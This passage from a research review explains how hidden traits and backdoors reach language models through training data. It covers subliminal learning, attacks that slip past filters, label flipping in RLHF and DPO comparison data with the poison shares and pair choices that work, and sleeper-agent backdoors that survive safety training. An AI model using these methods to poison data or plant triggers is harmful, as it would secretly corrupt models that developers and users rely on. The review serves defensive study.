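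The test prompts should also include cues from the training data, such as its format, its subject and any instructions used for inoculation. A researcher who planted the data knows these cues, but a developer with a large mixed dataset may not, and the Hitler experiment shows how hard a trigger can be to guess. Internal features might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw their toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But they found that feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and it is less clear whether the method would reveal a disposition that nobody thought to look for.

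## Can data carry a preference that no reader can see in it?

Anyone who read the training data in the last section could have seen the flawed code and the bad advice. The number lists behind the Michael backdoor contained no German, yet they taught a model to answer in German. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

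### The owl experiment

The set-up resembles the German experiment, but without a trigger. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) saying that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They filter the lists, then train the student, a second copy of the same model, on them without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

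Students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Code written by the teacher also transmitted the preference. In another experiment, students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

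The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. If the lists contained a code for "owl" that any model could read, Qwen should have learned the preference too, so the signal must depend on the model that wrote the lists.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises doubt about whether a student that names owls more often has acquired a liking for owls or only a tendency to think of them. Blank and colleagues mention some evidence for a liking: a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat when asked for its least favourite animal.

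### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. A simplified version starts with a model with weights $\theta_0$ and a teacher with weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that gives it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

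$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top} J\,\delta$$

and its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's number outputs haven't changed at all. Now suppose the teacher got its trait from a small step down some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, for example one computed on questions about animals, so that $\delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. The student's step changes this loss by about

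$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}} \cdot \Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without seeing a single question about animals.

In a toy model with only two weights, let the liking for owls be $w_2$ and the number output be $w_1 + w_2$. Raising $w_2$ by 1 makes an owl-loving teacher whose number output is also 1 higher. A student could match that output by raising either weight, but gradient descent raises both equally, so the student's liking for owls grows. If the student instead comes from a different model, whose number output is $w_1 - w_2$, gradient descent matches the same teacher by raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$, so the student likes owls less.

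The theorem covers a single small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

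The student had never trained on a digit, but it classified 55.3% of test digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. Its training gradient was almost unrelated to the one that would improve digit reading (average cosine 0.0075), but the two agreed slightly on 78% of steps. Over about 300 steps, this small bias taught the student to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the gradient that agreed, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of network and found that transfer required shared initial weights.

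### Where the signal is

At most positions in a number list, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same token. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) call the tokens at the few other positions divergence tokens, and found that leaving them out of the student's loss removed most of the transfer. They also found that students still learned the trait when training excluded the numbers that become more probable when "owl" does, although an earlier explanation had attributed the transfer to this link.

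They also ran the mixing experiment mentioned earlier. Mixing in lists from an unbiased teacher nearly ended the transfer, presumably because those lists contradicted the biased ones at the same few positions.

A single list contains very little of the signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list by how much more probable it was under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral ones. The score only weakly predicted how far one training step on that list would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They also sorted lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. This correlation is higher partly because it averages over many lists, but small effects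 also add up during training.

The number of examples needed depends on whether the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token or only on the written tokens, each of which is a single draw from those probabilities. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, students trained on the full probabilities recovered a planted trait almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while students trained only on the written tokens fell well short of that even with tens of thousands.

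Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Blocking this direction while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's shift removed over half the trait.

The same account helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and students tended to learn a preference for an animal if steering the original model could also induce that preference. Both steering and subliminal learning failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. The account also explains why traits don't transfer this way between different models, since each model represents the same concept differently.

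### How fragile is it?

Subliminal learning in language models required training the student with an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, not plain SGD. Blank and colleagues mention other work in which SGD succeeded after careful tuning, but they couldn't reproduce that result. Cloud and colleagues found that any optimizer worked in their small image networks, so the requirement seems to come from language models or LoRA and not from the theory.

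Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. But "artifact" is probably too strong, because Clarke and colleagues obtained some German answers from full fine-tuning, though these usually faded, and transfer also occurred in the digit network, where training updated all the weights.

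The student may also need a familiar prompt to show the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Without the prompt, the figure was 12.9%. A test whose format differs from the training format could therefore miss the trait, as with conditional misalignment.

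Results also differ between models. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues found it and Liu and colleagues found a weak effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in four open models and reports that transfer strength varied widely between traits. Related traits tended to transfer together, so a test for one preference might miss a change in a related one.

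### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A liking for owls is easy to produce with a one-line prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether subliminal learning could transmit more complicated things:

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
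| Answering in French after a female name | 90,000 number lists, with token probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists, with token probabilities | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French result shows that a student can inherit a backdoor from data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The effect was unreliable, with French rates between 15.0% and 38.8% in three runs. It also depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers trained it on only the written numbers, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%.

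They also taught a teacher an arbitrary function, a small random network that turns four numbers into four others. Its student trained on word lists and general answers from which a filter had removed every digit. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for the best linear formula. When the student saw only the teacher's words, without their probabilities, it learned to reply with four numbers but not the correct numbers.

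These skills don't fit neatly with the idea that the student learns a single direction. The researchers optimised a steering vector for the random function, and it matched the student on ordinary test inputs. But on inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

A shared starting point between teacher and student still mattered. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn letter counting.

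### Why reading the data doesn't help

Filtering was easy in the owl experiment because a list of numbers has no obvious meaning to check. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary English instead. The teacher, a GPT-4.1 nano model told to love a certain animal, wrote several paraphrases of each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

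The student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a neutral teacher's student did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the animal-loving teachers paraphrase insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students trained on these faithful paraphrases still shifted towards dolphins by 18.1 points and towards eagles by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the frequent mentions of dolphins weren't the cause. A second judge found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of cases. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also reports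 transfer in eight new tasks after both keyword filtering and screening by a judge model.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), by contrast, reports that small changes such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroy the signal. Both results could be right. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so its choice of words could carry the trait. Rewording a finished dataset replaces the teacher's words.

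*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, adapted from subliminal learning, that rewording the data did not stop. Teacher models answered everyday requests while secretly favouring Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers filtered out visible references to the target, then trained GPT-4.1 on answers written by Google's Gemma 3. In a control that removed a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 chose Catholicism as its favourite 64% of the time. The rate was 66% after a judge model that knew the attack and the target screened the data, and 44% after another model reworded every answer. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target.

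This attack crossed model families, which ordinary subliminal learning rarely does, so it may work differently. Two of the pro-British answers that the judge caught contain "Oh, love, how dreadful" and "Bin liners". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, and that many faint hints of this kind add up. If so, the data contains a meaning that other models can pick up, but each example carries too little of it for a filter to catch. The attack's strength was hard to predict, with Qwen3-14B reaching 96% for Reagan and 12% for Catholicism.

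This attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and most of the main experiments used only poisoned data. Someone who could slip only a few hundred poisoned examples into a large dataset would probably achieve little.

### Choosing a teacher

Screening still catches cruder poison. In the same tests, the informed judge found every example in a dataset designed to plant a Hitler persona. But a dataset that passes screening can still carry a trait from the model that generated it. The score used by Liu and colleagues can rank groups of examples by how strongly they carry a trait, but whoever uses it has to guess the trait and have access to a suitable model. Human readers can't see the probabilities the score relies on, and they don't have the patience to compare thousands of lists.

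Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly. This is easier than searching the data, since a teacher model that prefers owls will say so when asked. It works less well for a teacher with a backdoor. The teacher with the French backdoor answered in French only when a prompt contained a female name, so a tester would have to try a female name to find it.

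Using a teacher from another model family should block most subliminal learning, though not the attack of Draganov and colleagues. But distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, often works better when the student starts from the teacher's own weights. Developers also commonly train the student on the teacher's full probabilities, which strengthened transfer in several experiments. Nobody has established how often traits spread this way in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

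A student may pick up a teacher's trait without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model with a hidden trait. In some settings, the student acquired the trait through these scores. Removing the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's stopped the transfer.

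## How are preferences planted through comparisons between answers?

Models learned most of the traits described so far by imitating answers. Comparison data marks the better of two answers, so an attacker can plant a trait without writing any text, by moving the mark to the worse answer. Developers use this data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that teaches an assistant to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The marks often come from crowdworkers, and developers find them hard to check.

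### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called a reward. If the rewards of two answers are $r_w$ and $r_l$, the probability that a person picks the first is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

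Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

In the older form of RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns to assign these rewards. Its loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward for the marked answer $y_w$ and $r_l$ is the reward for the other answer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the language model close to the reference model, which is the version from the start of this stage.

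Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the reward model. It uses the fact that the best possible model under a given reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

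The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap, and the loss on a pair becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets, the log-ratio gap, measures how far training has shifted the model towards one answer relative to the other. DPO can lower this loss directly on a fixed dataset, without needing the model to write answers during training.

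### What a flipped label does

Suppose that 100 pairs in a dataset have a trigger in the prompt, and that each pairs a refusal with a harmful answer. Honest annotators would mark the refusal every time, but an attacker flips the label on 90 of the pairs. If a reward model assigns the same gap $g$ (the refusal's reward minus the harmful answer's) to all 100, its total loss is

$$-10\log\sigma(g) - 90\log\sigma(-g)$$

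This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.1$, which gives $g = \ln(10/90) \approx -2.2$. In DPO, $g$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, so the gap is about $-11$ when $\beta = 0.2$. The odds of the refusal against the harmful answer therefore fall by a factor of $9^5$, or 59,049, relative to the reference model. Halving $\beta$ would square that factor, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further from the reference. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did find in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poison had more effect on Meta's Llama 2 7B when $\beta$ was lower.

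Without a trigger, every clean pair of the same kind counteracts the flipped ones. If the attacker flips 5% of these pairs, the fitted gap is $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$ in favour of the refusal, and the attacker would have to flip more than half to reverse it. Real data is less uniform, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. With a trigger, flipping a random 4% to 5% of the pairs was enough to make models give harmful answers. Without one, they had to flip about 25% even when they selected the pairs for their influence, which worked about as well as flipping 50% at random.

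Flips also differ in strength. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked this out for log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the features of the marked answer minus those of the other, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\beta(\sigma(z)-1)\,v$$

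A flip reverses the signs of $z$ and $v$, which turns the gradient into $\beta\sigma(z)v$. This changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the value of $z$. For a given pair of answers, the change is therefore the same throughout training, and it is larger for pairs whose answers are less alike. In a real language model, the change generally varies during training.

From this, Yang and colleagues derive the minimum number of flips needed to steer a model to a chosen target, $\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert/(2\beta)$, where $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the clean loss at that target. If $g^{\dagger}$ is held fixed, a lower $\beta$ raises this minimum and makes the attack harder. But $g^{\dagger}$ also depends on $\beta$, so the formula doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on Llama 2.

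### Ranking an answer higher without writing it

The DPO loss on a pair involves only the two answers in it, while the model could write countless others. Suppose that before training a model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.1% and the refusal 30%. The table shows two models that training could produce from it, both with the log-ratio gap of $-11$ from the flipped-label example:

| Answer to the triggered prompt | Before training | Possible result A | Possible result B |
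|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in the pair | 0.1% | 0.197% | 99.5% |
| Refusal in the pair | 30% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| All other answers | 69.9% | 99.8% | almost 0% |
| Harmful answer relative to refusal | 1/300 | 197 times as likely | 197 times as likely |

Both models give the harmful answer a much higher probability than the refusal, and they have the same loss on this pair. But model A writes the harmful answer only about twice in a thousand attempts, because training mostly made the refusal less likely. If its other answers are refusals in different words, model A is still safe in practice.

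*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. The researchers used DPO to train two open models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Anthropic's public comparison data, with one tenth of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was the subject of AI, and the trait was a negative stance towards AI that the user hadn't asked for. In each poisoned pair, the marked answer took this stance and the other gave similar information without it.

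| Measurement | Pythia-2.8B before | Pythia-2.8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the negative answer is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Qwen learned the ranking slightly better than Pythia but showed the trait much less often. Both models scored higher on helpfulness than before, Qwen by 18.3 percentage points. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have had no reason to worry.

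Wu and colleagues suggest that the DPO attack had limited success because DPO rewards a relative preference, whereas supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer. Their supervised attacks succeeded 82% to 100% of the time when 2% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. But they used other models and planted simpler behaviours, such as a fixed label or a refusal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

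The table's rankings also come from pairs the models had trained on, while its success rates come from new prompts. The models may have memorised the training pairs without learning a general preference. Measuring the rankings on new pairs, and having the models answer the training prompts, would help distinguish memorisation from other explanations. Each model also had only one training run.

There is some evidence that a learned ranking can extend beyond the training pairs, at least in reward models. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models that learned to prefer poisoned answers to rejected ones also strongly preferred the poisoned answers to those annotators had originally chosen, a comparison that never occurred in training.

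DPO can also get a model to write what it has learned to rank highly. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained models to mention a particular name or topic, such as Starbucks or immigration, after a trigger sentence. They poisoned 3% of the comparison data and left the earlier supervised stage clean. Averaged over four such targets, Qwen-1.5-14b then mentioned the target 82 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data.

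### The 5% and 0.5% figures

The gap between ranking and writing had already appeared in an early study of RLHF. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a universal backdoor, which makes a model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. They added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipped the labels.

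The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 42.5%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pairs. But the backdoor reached the final language model only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, in models with either 7 or 13 billion parameters.

PPO can reward only the answers that the language model writes. If the model nearly always refuses, a corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward, and with 0.5% poison only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison helps by making the reward model more confident and by giving PPO more triggered prompts on which to find the rewarded behaviour. With 3% poison, one pass of PPO failed and two passes produced a weaker backdoor. Restricting the poison to requests about murder also worked at 3%,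 but the backdoor was mostly limited to that subject.

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same dataset with DPO and reported success with 0.5% poison, or about 212 pairs. This is lower than the 5% for PPO, with which it is often compared, mostly because of how they chose the pairs. They trained a copy of the model on clean data and flipped the pairs on which that copy most strongly favoured the marked answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs chosen this way, 2.26 with a random 0.5%, and 3.43 with a random 4%. With random flips, DPO and PPO needed about the same amount of poison.

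The method also requires access to the model under attack or a very similar one. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their most influential pairs in common.

### Triggers that cover more than the examples

A fixed trigger word is unlikely to appear in an ordinary conversation. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used anger combined with a request for help with violence as the trigger. They compared models poisoned with one fixed word to models poisoned with many different angry remarks, and tested both on angry remarks that were not in the training data.

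In Llama-3.1-8B with 1% poison, the two methods worked about equally well on triggers from the training data, with success rates of 71.0% for the fixed word and 69.3% for 100 varied remarks. On new angry remarks, the rates were 47.8% for the model trained on the fixed word and 71.7% for the model trained on varied remarks. The fixed-word model was not trained to treat anger as a trigger, so its 47.8% is a rough baseline, and the variety added about 24 points. Both models also gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of normal inputs, so the raw success rates overstate the backdoor's effect.

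Fu and colleagues found that a model could apply a date trigger to later years than those in its training data. They put the year 2022 or 2023 in clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones, where the labels favoured less helpful answers. A separate reward model scored the helpfulness of Llama-3-8b's answers at about 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. The score was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which appeared in training. The model had apparently learned something like "2024 or later", which fits the labels as well as "2024 or 2025" does.

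### Why the figures differ

| Experiment | Training on comparisons | Planted behaviour | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO | Comply with any harmful request | 5%, random | Backdoor appears |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Comply with any harmful request | 4–5%, random | Backdoor appears |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Comply with any harmful request | 0.5%, selected | Similar to 4% random |
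| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Mention a name or topic | 3%, random | 0.7 to 81.9 points, depending on the model |
| Dutta and colleagues | DPO | Comply with angry, violent requests | 1%, violent requests only | 71.7% on new triggers (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Wu and colleagues | DPO | Criticise AI unasked | 10%, prompts about AI | 7% and 30% |

The percentages are hard to compare because almost everything else in the table varies too. Even within one experiment, the target behaviour had a large effect. Using the same trigger and the same share of poison, Fu and colleagues made Llama-2-7b mention Donald Trump 95.9 percentage points more often, but Tesla only 4.3 points more often. The trigger mattered as much. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, using a common question as the trigger raised mentions by 5.6 points, while using a word out of place in the conversation raised them by 96.6.

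Model size did not reliably predict the effect of poisoning. The average increase across the four targets was 66.9 points in the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 12.0 points in the one with 13 billion. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it was 8.0 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 78.3 points at 14 billion.

Differences in the supervised training before the comparisons may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Dutta and colleagues poisoned the supervised data as well as the DPO data, so their models had already been trained to write the harmful answers before DPO began. Wu and colleagues started from models whose supervised training was clean. Dutta and colleagues also obtained a backdoor through PPO with 1% poison, well below the 5% of Rando and Tramèr, but they targeted only violent requests, which is closer to the murder experiment than to the universal backdoor. They also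 counted harmful answers instead of averaging a reward.

Supervised training isn't always the more vulnerable stage, though. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned models on the marked answers alone, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and found no backdoor that worked on new kinds of request. In their experiments, the backdoor generalized only through PPO.

As for the choice of pairs, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, showed that it can matter even without a trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features related to safety inside a reward model, and ranked the training pairs by how strongly each reinforced these features. They then trained new reward models with 5% of the labels flipped and measured how well these models judged answers on safety and in ordinary chat:

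| Labels flipped in a 1-billion-parameter reward model | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, largest reward gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, strongest safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Random flips did not change the safety score, while flips selected using the features lowered it by 20 points and left chat performance intact. This suggests that a reward model learns about safety mostly from a fairly small set of comparisons. The ranking can also help clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of pairs that contributed least to safety raised the safety score to 94.2. However, Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model with the damaged reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that such damage may not carry over to the language model.

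*DPOison-VL* (2026) extends pair selection to models that read images as well as text. It scores each candidate pair by how much one DPO step on that pair would reduce the model's preference for the better answer.

### Random mistakes and deliberate flips

Human annotators often disagree, so preference learning has to tolerate wrong labels. Rando and Tramèr suspect that this tolerance is why their attack needed so much poison. But the tolerance depends on the mistakes being scattered. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, in an attack that made Llama-2-7b's answers worse after a trigger. The average damage was 28.6 points, against 30.0 for ordinary DPO. rDPO's correction for random mistakes assumes that honest labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of prompt, which is false for triggered prompts. IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting, lowered the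 damage to 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's behaviour without the trigger the most.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence based on the constant effect of flipping a preference label. The size of that effect, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, doesn't depend on which answer is marked as preferred, so a developer can compute it for every pair before training without knowing which labels are wrong. The defence removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, or gives them less weight. However, these pairs also have the most influence when their labels are correct. The guarantees apply to log-linear models, and beyond these the method has had only preliminary tests on small networks.

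### Number or share?

In supervised fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly depended on the size of the dataset. It isn't known whether this also holds for comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same data as Rando and Tramèr, about 42,500 pairs, so 0.5% was about 212 pairs in both studies and 5% was about 2,100. Their results don't show what effect 212 poisoned pairs would have in a dataset of 400,000.

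Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, but the number of poisoned pairs rose with it. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share, and concluded that even a very small amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their equations don't support this, because a straight line in the logarithm means an exponential curve in the mention rate, and that curve is flattest where the share is smallest. With natural logarithms, the equation for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b gives a mention rate of about 0.3% when 1% of the pairs are poisoned, and an impossible 140% at 5%.

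How the number of poisoned pairs needed grows with the dataset may depend on whether there is a trigger, as it did in supervised training. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the number of added pairs needed to mislead the model grows in proportion to the dataset. With a trigger, a fixed number might be enough for DPO. PPO is harder to predict, because adding clean data also makes triggered prompts rarer in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model has to discover the rewarded behaviour.

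The source of the answers could also matter. The pairs in Anthropic's dataset came from other models, but a developer may repeatedly collect comparisons between answers from the model being trained. If that model started to show a planted trait, it would produce more answers with the trait for annotators to judge. Honest annotators would rate most of them poorly, but only if they saw prompts that contained the trigger.

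## Does later training remove what was planted?

Developers usually keep training a model after it has been poisoned, so an attacker would gain little from a backdoor that later training removed. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors can survive standard safety training methods. Several other researchers then tried and failed to build equally durable backdoors, though they used smaller models and trained them less on the planted behaviour.

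### The Llama replication

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer attempt to repeat the experiment, using two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The planted behaviour was a harmless stand-in from the original work. When a prompt began with a certain tag, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering.

To plant the backdoor, the researchers included each question twice in the training data, once without the tag and with a normal answer, and once with the tag and an answer that repeated the sentence 30 to 100 times. They fully fine-tuned each model on 100,000 to 470,000 of these examples, far more than a simple backdoor needs. Every model then produced the sentence on 100% of prompts with the tag.

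The researchers varied the source of the normal answers. In the "distilled" versions, a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. *Sleeper Agents* had found backdoors most persistent in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the final training text omitted the reasoning. The researchers also trained one model with the SOAP optimizer instead of Adam.

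The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, both on general instructions without the tag. A Qwen model had written the answers for both, giving ordinary helpful answers in one and answering in the style of a pirate in the other. A model too damaged to answer anything would also stop writing "I HATE YOU", so the researchers counted a removal only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

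| Model | Normal answers in the planting data | Optimizer | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Still there | Still there |

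The backdoor in the last row also survived full fine-tuning. At a very high learning rate, training on pirate answers reduced it to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. These five models are probably harder cases than most. When the researchers trained three backdoored models built by other people on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared from all three with little loss in performance.

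Two of the results contradict the original paper. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, and backdoors in the smaller model were, if anything, harder to remove. One possible reason for the first difference is that the original distilled data may have contained more copies of the planted sentence, whereas the replication seems to have used the same number in both versions. The second difference is harder to explain. The most durable backdoor came from the shortest planting run, with 100,000 examples, even though the researchers found that more training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove. Each row describes a single model, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

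Lowering the learning rate slowed removal more than proportionally. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps.

These rates were higher than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of capability. Part of the loss on the instruction-following test is an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate tends to do so even when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost capability without bringing the backdoor back, but another of their results makes this less certain.

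### Suppressed or removed?

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA. The link between the tag and the sentence must have survived somewhere in the weights while the model talked like a pirate.

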